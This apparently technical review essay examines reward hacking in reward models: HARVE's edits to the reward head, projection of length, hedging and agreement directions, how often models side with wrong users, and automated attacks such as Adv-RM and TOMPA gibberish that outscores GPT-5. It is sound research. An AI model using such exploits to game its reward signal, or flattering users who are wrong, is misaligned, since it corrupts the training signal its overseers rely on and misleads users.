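Step 2 matters because a model can reward a pattern in some pairs and penalise it in others. InternLM2-20B scored the version padded with legal jargon higher in only 3 of 20 training pairs. Over all 20, the average shift had a cosine of −0.50 with w, so the model usually penalised the padding, and removing that direction would have erased a correct penalty. Over the three pairs where the padded version scored higher, the cosine was 0.32, so removing this direction takes away an undeserved reward.

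The drawback is that the samples are very small. Four of the 31 directions come from only three pairs each, so they must also reflect the subject matter of those legal questions. The held-out pairs test whether these directions capture anything general.

### Above α = 1, the reward becomes a penalty

The effect of the edit on one of HARVE's own directions follows from the formula. Since v already lies in the space that P projects onto, Pv = v, and

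w_new·v = w·v − αw·(Pv) = (1 − α)(w·v)

The original weight w·v is always positive, because Liu and colleagues averaged only pairs in which the hacked response had won. The new weight is zero at α = 1, so the pattern no longer affects the score, and negative above 1, so the pattern lowers the score. Liu and colleagues chose an α above 1 for each of the eight models. At α = 1.25, the penalty is a quarter as large as the original reward. For RM-Mistral, which has an α of 2.50, the penalty is one and a half times as large as the original reward.

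On RewardHackBench, a reward model should score the hacked response lower because it is always the worse one. An average gap of zero would still leave many pairs in the wrong order. For length, the gap should be zero, since Fein and colleagues compare two correct solutions.

Outside the benchmark, a penalty can do harm. One of the targeted patterns is hedge stripping, in which the hacked answer drops words such as "likely". A lawyer who states a settled rule without hedging is right to do so, and a head that penalises the absence of hedges may mark that answer down. Liu and colleagues don't test such cases, but an experiment by Fein and colleagues suggests what could happen. They added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, and measured the correlation between the level that the reward model preferred and whether it could identify the correct answer. They then removed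 the directions associated with the three levels, at different strengths:

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Setting α to 1.5, well within HARVE's range, removed nearly all of the useful relationship. Even α = 1 was too high for the two Llama models, which had been the best calibrated. Confidence is sometimes justified, so part of the weight on it was useful.

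### HARVE's results, checked against its tables

The table below gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better response, before and after the edit. The fine-tuning column shows the better of two runs that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison, on the targeted patterns only.

| Reward model | α | Targeted patterns | Fine-tuning | Untargeted patterns | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
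| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 58.4 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 62.5 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 54.3 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 76.9 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 84.5 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
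| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 73.6 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

The paper's text reports an average gain on targeted patterns of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 points over the better fine-tuning run. The rows of its table average 24.0 and 16.6 points, so the text understates the result. These gains were measured on held-out pairs, so the directions generalise to new pairs with the same kind of flaw, even though they were estimated from very few examples.

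The paper's text reports an improvement on untargeted patterns in all eight models, but its table shows small drops in three of them (0.4 points in GRM, 1.6 in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 in InternLM2-20B). The average change is a gain of 1.0 point, but the better fine-tuning run outperformed HARVE on these patterns in five of the eight models.

Some models lost more accuracy in individual RM-Bench domains than the averages show. GRM's accuracy rose from 31.8 to 64.3 per cent on chat but fell from 36.2 to 28.9 on mathematics. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B lost 7 points on code, and InternLM2-1.8B lost accuracy in four of five domains. The mean gain over the eight models is 5.3 points (the text gives 2.4), and RM-Mistral accounts for about half of it. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of side effects.

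The comparison with fine-tuning is weak evidence on whether the head is a better place to intervene than the layers below it. Both runs froze the reward head and trained small adapters in all the other layers, on 628 or 942 pairs, of which only 157 came from RewardHackBench. This hardly changed the results for some models. InternLM2-20B, for example, went from 73.2 to at most 75.4 per cent on the targeted patterns. A more informative baseline would freeze the other layers and retrain only the head on the same 157 pairs, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did with image classifiers. It would show whether HARVE's geometric method works better than ordinary training of the same weights.

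### Is HARVE only removing a preference for style?

Most of HARVE's directions overlap with a general style direction. Liu and colleagues computed the style direction from sound responses to the untargeted patterns, subtracting the average final hidden state of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter. Its cosine with the hacking directions averaged 0.40. They then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a part perpendicular to it, and removed each part separately.

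Removing only the style part of the direction lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing the rest raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. HARVE therefore does more than correct a preference for long or polished answers. The effect of removing style varied widely between models, from a loss of 15.4 points in InternLM2-1.8B to a gain of 8.6 in GRM.

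Liu and colleagues conclude from the large combined gain that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. A linear head leaves no room for that. Write a hacking direction as v = cs + du, where s is the style direction, u is the remainder, and c and d are the proportions of each. The reward for the pattern is

w·v = c(w·s) + d(w·u)

With α = 1, removing s deletes the first term, removing u deletes the second, and removing v brings the total to zero. The average effects of removing s and u on the score gap therefore sum exactly to the average effect of removing v.

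Accuracy does not add up in the same way, because it changes only when the order of a pair changes. Suppose a hacked response leads by 0.9 in reward, and removing either part lowers its reward by 0.5. Removing one part leaves it ahead by 0.4, so accuracy stays the same. Removing both puts it behind by 0.1, so the pair is now ranked correctly. This threshold effect could explain the whole difference between 16.7 points and the sum of the separate effects.

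### What the final hidden state must already contain

An edited head can only use differences present in h. At the average cosine of 0.24 given earlier for the pairs that fooled the models, removing one hacking direction with α = 1 turns the head by only 14 degrees. The edited head gives a negative weight to the part of the shift that had zero weight in the old head, and this offsets the part that raised the reward. If the shift had pointed exactly along w, there would have been no other part to offset it, and the same edit would have reduced the whole head to zero.

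Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states, h, to tell long solutions from short ones. It ranked a random long solution above a random short one 84 per cent of the time in DeBERTa and over 99 per cent of the time in the four newer models. After they deleted the classifier's direction from h and trained a new classifier, these rates fell to between 51 and 77 per cent. For hedging, the rates fell from 81–100 per cent to at most 56 per cent. Most of the information that a linear classifier could use lay along a single direction, except in the smallest Skywork model, where the rate for length was still 77 per cent.

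A head with 4,096 weights can put almost any 157 pairs in the right order, so success on the training pairs would be weak evidence. Both teams tested on new pairs, where changing the head's weights improved the rankings even though the hidden states stayed the same. The errors that the edits corrected were therefore in the readout. HARVE still leaves between 8 and 21 per cent of the targeted pairs in the wrong order. These remaining errors could be blind spots, or the directions could be too crude to correct them.

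HARVE's directions, which run from sound to hacked answers, may partly capture GPT-5-mini's rewriting habits, because that model wrote all the hacked versions in the targeted patterns. Penalizing those habits would raise accuracy on held-out pairs made in the same way. This can't explain all of the gains, since RM-Mistral also improved by 18 points on off-topic answers from an older benchmark and by 21 points on RM-Bench. But InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell by 3 and 5 points on the two groups of pairs from the older benchmark.

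None of this shows where a cue enters the score. In the earlier toy network, zeroing the head's weight on length would work just as well if layer 5 or 15, instead of layer 30, had copied the word count to that axis. The same ambiguity appears in a real model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Sun and colleagues raised its accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by 9.2 points by suppressing Markdown features in its early layers, and Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of a version of it by 6.5 points by editing only the head.

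## Why is agreement with the user harder to remove than length?

Padding a correct solution leaves it correct, so a developer can set the weight on length to zero and lose little. Agreement is harder to remove because it does improve a response, but only when the user is right. When Fein and colleagues removed an agreement direction from the final hidden state, reward models became slightly less likely to favor responses that agreed with mistaken users, but much less likely to favor responses that accepted correct help from users.

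### How often reward models side with a mistaken user

The test uses multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MMLU, as well as PlausibleQA, which has deliberately plausible wrong answers, and BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The reward model first scores the options with no hint, and the researchers keep only the questions on which the correct option scores highest. They then add "I think the answer is" and a right or wrong answer to the user's message, and check whether the model favours the suggested answer. The filter removes questions the model got wrong without a hint, where deferring to the user might be reasonable.

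| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user (%) | Sides with a right user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

Each model had already ranked the right answer first on every one of these questions, so ideally it would side with a wrong user 0 per cent of the time and pick the right answer 100 per cent of the time when the user endorsed it. DeBERTa picked the right answer only 60.2 per cent of the time when the user endorsed it. Adding any sentence to the prompt may change this model's rankings, in which case part of the 63.3 per cent rate at which it sided with a wrong user is instability, not deference. A control with a neutral sentence would measure how much. Instability can't explain the result for AllenAI's model, which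 almost always picked the right answer when the user endorsed it but sided with a wrong user in more than half of cases.

The rates also depend on the subject. Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B favoured agreement with a wrong user on 51.0 per cent of the maths questions but only 11.7 per cent of the PlausibleQA questions.

### Deleting the agreement direction

To find the direction, Fein and colleagues put a suggested answer in the user's message and compared the final hidden states for a response that repeats it with those for a response that gives another answer. They then projected out the average difference, as they had for length. The table shows the effect as a plain average over the four datasets. Its last column covers questions that the model gets wrong without a suggestion, where a correct suggestion can help.

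| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user (%) | Accepts help from a right user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

Across the five models, siding with a user who was wrong fell by 5.6 points on average, and accepting help from a user who was right fell by 24.1 points.

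The algebra of projection helps to explain why the two rates fall together. Let Δh be the final hidden state of the agreeing response minus that of its rival. Projecting out p changes the score gap between them by

−(w·p)(p·Δh)

If p records only agreement, p·Δh is positive whether the user is right or wrong, so both rates should move in the same direction. They did in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, both falling in 17 and rising in two.

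The exception is AllenAI's model on maths, where siding with wrong users rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent and accepting correct help fell from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent. For both changes to happen, p·Δh must have had opposite signs in the two kinds of pair, at least in many of the pairs that changed, so p must have partly separated right answers from wrong ones there. This could come from how p was measured. If most of the suggestions used to find p were correct, most of the agreeing responses were correct too, and p would reflect correctness as well as agreement.

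### What it means to share a direction with a useful signal

Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is co-linear with useful signals in the model's activations. This suggests that their directions overlap, like the cue and quality directions separated by a small angle θ in the earlier example. But the trade-off would appear even if the agreement direction didn't overlap with any other.

Suppose the score gap between the user's answer and its best rival is e + g, where e is the model's own evidence for the user's answer and g is a fixed bonus for agreement. Take g = 1.5 and two questions:

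- The model favours the right answer, and the user suggests a wrong one. Then e = −1, the gap is +0.5, and the bonus causes a mistake.
- The model favours a wrong answer, and the user suggests the right one. Again e = −1 and the gap is +0.5, but now the bonus corrects the model.

The reward head receives the same numbers in both cases, so no value of g can be right for both. The best overall value depends on how reliable users are. With four options, a user who is right 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong answers raises the odds of the suggested answer against any other sevenfold (0.7 against 0.1). That justifies a bonus of ln 7, or about 1.95, if users' errors are independent of the model's. Under these assumptions, even a well-calibrated model would sometimes abandon a right answer it only narrowly favoured, so a target of zero is a little strict.

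Measuring accuracy on prompts with no user suggestion would help to tell the two explanations apart. Correcting for agreement should lower this accuracy if the agreement direction overlaps with quality, and leave it unchanged if agreement has its own axis. The paper reports RewardBench 2 results for the length, position and uncertainty corrections, but not for the agreement correction.

The simple sum can't fully explain agreement with the user, however. If it did, removing g would end nearly all siding with wrong users on questions that a model gets right unaided, but the projection removed only about an eighth of it. The size of the bonus may vary from question to question, so that subtracting along one average direction leaves much of it in place. Or the suggestion may change e itself, by causing the layers that evaluate the wrong answer to rate it higher. That would be an error in the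 representation, like the flattering answer in the toy model.

Preference data can teach a reward model to give a bonus for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that when users made valid factual claims, the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, by 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, the margin for these invalid claims was slightly negative. Some data therefore favor agreement mainly when the user's claim is valid, but Chatbot Arena's voters also favored it when the claim was invalid.

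Chat models also defer to sources other than the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models revised their answers towards claims from every type of source tested, and did so more strongly when the source seemed trustworthy. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. This fits the idea that deferring to sources is a useful habit that gives the user too much weight, though the experiments did not involve reward models.

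### Iterative null-space projection

For length and hedging, Fein and colleagues found that deleting one classifier's direction left little information for a second classifier to use in most models. They ran the same test on three other biases. The table shows how often each classifier ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, as a range over the five reward models. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

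| Groups to separate | First classifier (%) | After deleting one direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer position and the rest | 64–94 | 51–54 |
| Different models' writing styles | 66–85 | 53–62 |
| Agreement with a wrong user and with a right user | 49–77 | 38–53 |

Unlike the other rows, the last row tests whether the hidden state separates deserved from undeserved agreement, because both of its groups consist of agreeing responses. Without disagreeing responses for comparison, it doesn't measure how many directions agreement occupies. The researchers take the low first figures as a sign that the two kinds of agreement share a direction, and the figures below 50 as consistent with redundant encoding. But reversing the predictions of a classifier that scores 38 would give 62, so the low second figures may just reflect an unstable fit.

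The first figures also don't show that the information is absent. The classifier pools responses to different questions, whereas a reward model only has to rank responses to the same question. If the right answer always scored 1 point above the wrong one, but the typical score varied by 10 points between questions, the model would rank every pair correctly, yet a classifier using those scores would do little better than guessing. Training the classifier on differences between responses to the same question would avoid this problem.

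Even so, the pooled figures seem to track how often a model sides with wrong users. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has the highest figure (77), does so least often, and DeBERTa, which has the lowest (49), does so most often. The other three models fall in between on both measures, though five models are too few to establish a relationship.

### Why HARVE appears to succeed

In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues edit the reward head and report better results on a category they call sycophantic. All eight of their models improved, and the average share of pairs in which the sound response scored higher rose from 76.8 to 90.2 per cent. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B rose from 64.8 to 89.5 per cent. Fine-tuning did better than editing the head on one model, RM-Mistral, with 93.8 per cent against 87.6.

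Little of this concerns agreement with a stated wrong answer. The category combines three patterns from legal questions: reasoning skewed towards the outcome the user wants, disclaimers in place of an answer, and missing caveats. The edit targeted missing caveats in all eight models but skewed reasoning in only two, because most models already handled the latter well. GRM, for example, scored 74.3 per cent on skewed reasoning, 98.6 on disclaimers and 21.4 on missing caveats before the edit. Even if the edit had raised the first two scores to 100, missing caveats would account for at least 63 per cent of the total gain. Missing caveats resemble the bias against hedging, which Fein and colleagues also removed successfully.

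The two models with bent reasoning as a target give only weak evidence about an agreement direction. In RM-Mistral, the direction comes from just three pairs. In InternLM2-1.8B, it has a cosine of 0.84 with the general style direction, so about 70 per cent of its squared length lies along that style direction.

The benchmark also can't measure any harm the edit does, because no pair has a user whose preferred conclusion is correct. Projecting out agreement would also look successful if tested only on users who are wrong. On BigBench, it cut the rate at which Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B sided with wrong users from 54.5 to 30.2 per cent. Only a separate test with users who were right showed that the rate of accepted help fell from 65.9 to 26.2 per cent.

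Of the six concept directions that Nadaf compared with w in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, agreement had the highest cosine, at 0.34. Adding the agreement direction also raised the score in a straight line. But the library adds directions at the last layer by default, where only the normalisation and the linear head remain, so almost any direction would give a nearly straight line. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents agreement linearly than Nadaf suggests.

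Nadaf also suggests subtracting the agreement direction from w, but did not try it. At a cosine of 0.34, the direction accounts for about 12 per cent of the squared length of w, and removing it would rotate w by 20 degrees. Whether that would do harm depends on what else lies along the direction, which the straight line does not show.

### Comparing the user's claim with what the model knows

A reward head can use information about whether agreement is warranted only if an earlier layer has computed it. For a yes-or-no question, let t be +1 if the user's claim is true and −1 if it is false, and let a be +1 if the response agrees and −1 if it disagrees. The response is correct when t × a = +1.

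Suppose the final hidden state records t and a on separate axes. Two responses to the same prompt share the same t, so the agreeing response minus the disagreeing one is

Δh = (t, 1) − (t, −1) = (0, 2)

The truth of the claim, t, cancels out when the reward for agreeing is compared with the reward for disagreeing. Any weights w therefore reward agreement equally for right and wrong users, even though the hidden state records which users are right. To treat them differently, the head needs a third entry containing the product of t and agreement, a, because a linear map can't multiply two of its inputs. An earlier layer must compare the user's claim with the facts stored in the model and write the result where the head can use it.

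Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as a similar product, which counts agreement only when the user's implied belief is false. They also show why equalising the average scores of agreeing and disagreeing responses may not be enough. Under weak optimisation, a policy becomes more sycophantic if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can do the same, even if the average favours corrections.

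The newer reward models evidently make the comparison to some extent, since they favor agreement far more often when the user is right than when the user is wrong. DeBERTa favors it almost equally often in both cases, even though it ranked the right answers first when the user made no suggestion.

### Evidence from individual layers

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, appear to be the only researchers who have compared a reward model's layers for sycophancy. They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell sycophantic responses from others, using about 400 examples. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent in layers 12 to 25 and reached 94 per cent at layer 16, which they chose for their correction.

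Their first training set contained only questions of opinion, which taught the probe to treat all agreement as sycophantic. They therefore added 100 questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. But if the four combinations of right and wrong user and assistant were equally common in those 100 questions, a probe that detected only agreement would fail on just 25 of the 398 examples and still score about 94 per cent. The reported accuracy therefore can't show that layer 16 separates deserved from undeserved agreement.

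Papadatos and Freedman corrected the reward model's score by subtracting a multiple of the probe's output. They used best-of-N selection to choose feedback on poems that users said they liked or disliked. With the original score from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew. This happened less with the corrected score. Another model, Starling-RM, already reduced this kind of sycophancy without the correction. Because no opinion of a poem is objectively right, the experiment can't show whether the correction also penalizes feedback for agreeing with users who are right.

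In *Gotta Catch them all*, a layer-by-layer study of chat models, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) separated three kinds of sycophancy perfectly with linear classifiers from layer 14 onwards, although a classifier that saw only the text was right 57.8 per cent of the time. If reward models also keep these kinds apart, a single average agreement direction would mix them together.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) places the cause of sycophancy in late layers, because swapping activations there between prompts with and without a user's opinion turned the behaviour on and off. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the swap was at layer 32, the last layer. Replacing the last token's state there replaces nearly everything that determines the next word, so the swap would change the answer no matter where in the network the user's opinion had taken effect.

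## What do strings found by automated search do inside the model?

The exploits discussed so far are mostly readable text with features that a person suspected in advance. Researchers can also train an attacker on the reward model's scores, which may find inputs that nobody would think to write. Two teams have done this, and one found gibberish that a leading reward model scores far above GPT-5's answers. Neither team examined the models' internals, and there appears to be no published layer-by-layer study of such strings. The last two steps of the computation, the normalisation and the reward head, still limit what such a string can do.

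### Responses on which two reward models disagree

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker earns a high reward when the target reward model scores its response above the average for ordinary responses and a second reward model scores the same response low. The method uses the second model because an attacker trained only to raise the target's score can succeed by writing good answers. When the researchers instead trained a policy for three times as long as usual, it often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

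The attacks targeted three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeds if the target model scores the attacker's response above another response to the same prompt, but a judge prefers the other response.

| Target | Weakness found | Success, human judges (%) | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge (%) | Success, Llama 405B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100 | 99 | 99 |
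| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nonsense in the middle of a long text | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Missing punctuation | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The human figures come from 50 examples per method, so they could easily be off by five points or more. But they are far higher than the figures for swapping in synonyms or over-training a policy, which never exceeded 24 per cent. The figure from Llama 405B may be low because the examples fooled that judge too, which Bukharin and colleagues warn can happen.

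In the reported results, attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. The method partly explains this. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron was the comparison model in the attacks on the other two targets, so the search favoured responses that it scored low, and those attacks could hardly have fooled it. The lack of transfer from the 70-billion to the 340-billion model is better evidence that their weaknesses differ, because that attack did not use the 340-billion model for comparison.

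The three weaknesses may also be different kinds of fault. A response needs only an above-average score to qualify, so an attack can succeed with a flaw that has little effect on the score. Nonsense in the middle of a long text could be such a flaw if the surrounding text produces the high score and the nonsense barely changes the final hidden state. Deleting the nonsense and scoring the text again would show whether it raises the score or has little effect, but the researchers don't report this test. A response that only repeats the prompt has no good text around it to raise the score, so its high score looks more like an extreme case of the word-overlap cue that Shinoda and colleagues studied.

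### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks to train their own reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than to repair the three large models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than an adversarial one. They attacked the new model, added its failures to the data and trained again from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

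The retrained model scored 84.0 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 83.3 for conventional training, so the added robustness did not reduce accuracy there. Policies trained against it kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. In a simulated setting, where another reward model stood in for human preferences, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the examples are too similar.

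The retraining shows that a reward model can learn to reject these responses, but the researchers trained every layer, so the result doesn't show which layers have to change.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, dropped the requirement that an attack be readable. In their method, TOMPA, a language model writes a response, a fixed scrambling replaces its tokens with others, and the reward model scores the result. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise that score, which is all the attacker needs from the reward model.

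The researchers mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but also tested a sister model built on Qwen3-8B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained the main target with the Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs, and it outperformed the other open reward models on seven benchmarks. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers scored eight attack strings and compared them with GPT-5's answer. They tried two ways of scrambling the attacker's tokens: reading them with a different model's vocabulary and shuffling the vocabulary.

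| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Beats GPT-5 (%) | Qwen-based model: mean score | Beats GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0 | −7.9 | 1.0 |
| Attack with mismatched vocabularies | 33.6 | 97.6 | 16.9 | 97.9 |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100 | 14.8 | 92.9 |

The shuffled-vocabulary attack beats GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points. In the example that Skywork publishes with the Llama-based model, a correct solution to a word problem beats a wrong one by only 19.4 points (23.0 to 3.6). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a deficit of 26.3 points would give GPT-5's answer about four chances in a trillion of being preferred.

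An ordinary policy is unlikely to find these strings, because the KL penalty discourages such text. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. At the penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, a gain of 26.3 points would offset a KL divergence of about 660 (26.3 / 0.04), or 0.32 per token over the attacks' limit of 2,048 tokens. A policy that always wrote one such string would therefore gain overall only if the starting policy gave its tokens a geometric mean probability of at least 73 per cent. Gibberish would rarely meet that condition, except perhaps where it repeats itself. This is only a rough guide, because the right penalty weight depends on the scale of the scores.

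### Normalisation puts a ceiling on the score

The last two steps of the Llama-based model put a fixed upper limit on its score. Skywork's instructions load the model as a standard classifier with a single output. A Hugging Face forum post, *CodeLama LlamaForSequenceClassification*, quotes the line of library code that defines this output layer for Llama models. That line turns off the constant b, so the score is exactly w·h. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues also write the score without a constant for smaller models in the same series.

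Before the head comes the final normalisation. It divides the residual stream at the last token by the root mean square of its entries, which gives a vector u of length √d. With 4,096 entries, that length is 64 for every text. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, confirmed the geometric constraint that this step imposes in the outputs of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, the families behind the two attacked models. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero makes the vector very slightly shorter.)

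The normalisation then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, so h = γ ⊙ u, where γ holds the gains and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) points out that this turns the sphere into an ellipsoid unless all the gains are the same size. The length of h is therefore only approximately fixed, and a longer h can score higher without being at a smaller angle to w. For example, gains of 1 and 2 turn the states (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 2.83). Both make the same angle with w = (1, 1), but the second scores twice as high because it is twice as long.

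Moving the gains into the head closes the loophole. With w′ = γ ⊙ w,

r = w·(γ ⊙ u) = w′·u = 64 ‖w′‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between u and w′. Training fixes w′, so no text can score above C = 64 ‖w′‖, and the angle is the only thing that a text can change. Doubling the whole residual stream leaves the score as it was. A string that scores 2.5 times as high as GPT-5's answers must have a cosine with w′ that is 2.5 times as large, which means that it turns the final state towards w′.

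Zhang and colleagues don't report C, but anyone can compute it from the gains and the head's weights, which are public. In their results, the best of the eight shuffled-vocabulary strings for each prompt scored 44.5 on average, so C is at least 44.5. An answer with GPT-5's average score of 17.5 therefore has a cosine of at most 17.5 / 44.5 = 0.39, or an angle of at least 67 degrees. The table shows the angles that the mean scores imply for three possible values of C.

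| Text | C = 50 | C = 100 | C = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 94° | 92° | 91° |
| GPT-5's answers | 70° | 80° | 85° |
| Attack with mismatched vocabularies | 48° | 70° | 80° |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 29° | 64° | 77° |

If C is close to 50, the attack has nearly reached the highest score the model can give. If C is 200, the gibberish and the good answers both lie nearly at right angles to w′, and a longer search might find strings that score much higher. In either case, at least 85 per cent of the squared length of a typical GPT-5 answer's state is at right angles to w′, so the head ignores it. As with the readable hacks, this means a better head could exist, but doesn't show that one does.

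### Why the angle does not identify the layer

A string can turn the last token's state towards w′ by increasing the state's component along w′ or by shrinking the rest. Suppose that, before normalisation, the state has length 10, with a component of 2 along w′ and 9.8 at right angles to it, so its cosine with w′ is 0.2. The string could raise the cosine to 0.5 by increasing the first component to 5.7 or by shrinking the second to 3.5, with the other unchanged. In the second case, no layer has written anything extra in favour of the response. The state contains less of everything else, which is conceivable for text with no content to represent.

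Either change could begin at any depth. An early layer could write directly along w′, and the residual stream would carry the result to the final readout. It could also respond to an odd token, causing a late MLP to write along w′. The middle layers could also fail to build their usual representation of the answer. All three routes can produce the same angle, and so the same score.

The strings contain material that might disturb the first layers. One published sample from the mismatched-vocabulary attack is full of a reserved control token that doesn't appear in ordinary text, so the model has had little chance to learn a sensible vector for it. But such tokens can't be necessary, because the shuffled-vocabulary scheme left the designated control tokens in place and reached higher scores on the Llama-based model with fragments of code and several languages.

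### Random tokens score badly

Random tokens scored poorly, averaging −3.4 on the Llama-based model, and none of them beat GPT-5's answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that being unlike the training data is not enough for text to score well, and that the search has to find particular patterns.

Their record of the training run supports this with a second kind of gibberish. Before any training, the attacker's shuffled text averaged −18.2, well below random tokens. In terms of angles, the model turned away from w′ on this text about as far as it turned towards w′ on GPT-5's answers. Some part of the network therefore responds strongly to this sort of gibberish, and in the right direction. A shuffled response also keeps the repetitions of normal language, because each common word becomes the same wrong token every time, so repetition alone doesn't produce a high score either. (The random sequences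 were always 2,048 tokens long and the untrained attacker's responses may have been shorter, so length could account for some of the difference between the two.)

The successful strings must either avoid triggering the signal that lowers the score of other gibberish or outweigh it. If the signal is still present in the final hidden state, a head that gave it more weight could reject the strings. If the strings never trigger the signal, the layers that produce it have to change.

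Although random tokens score low, the successful strings may still produce abnormal internal states. The search may have found one of the few unusual regions that lie in the direction of w′. Some training-time defences check for outliers of this kind.

### Most of the score comes from the last eighth of the string

Zhang and colleagues truncated the mismatched-vocabulary strings at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048. If each part of the string had contributed equally, the average at 1,792 tokens would have been 29.

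A small bonus from each odd token can't explain the jump. Normalisation can't turn steady growth into a late jump, because the cosine rises more and more slowly if the component along w′ grows steadily and the rest of the state stays the same size. The jump must therefore come from the layers below, and attention must play a part, because the head only uses the last token. The text isn't too long for the model either, since Skywork trained it on examples of up to 16,384 tokens.

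The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the length of the sequence. But the attacker received a score only for its finished output, so nothing pushed it to make the first 1,792 tokens score well alone. The last 256 tokens may contain the effective pattern, or they may work only after a long run of similar text. Scoring those tokens alone, or moving them earlier in a string of the same length, would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers tested truncation on only one of the two schemes and one of the two models, so the higher-scoring strings may behave differently.

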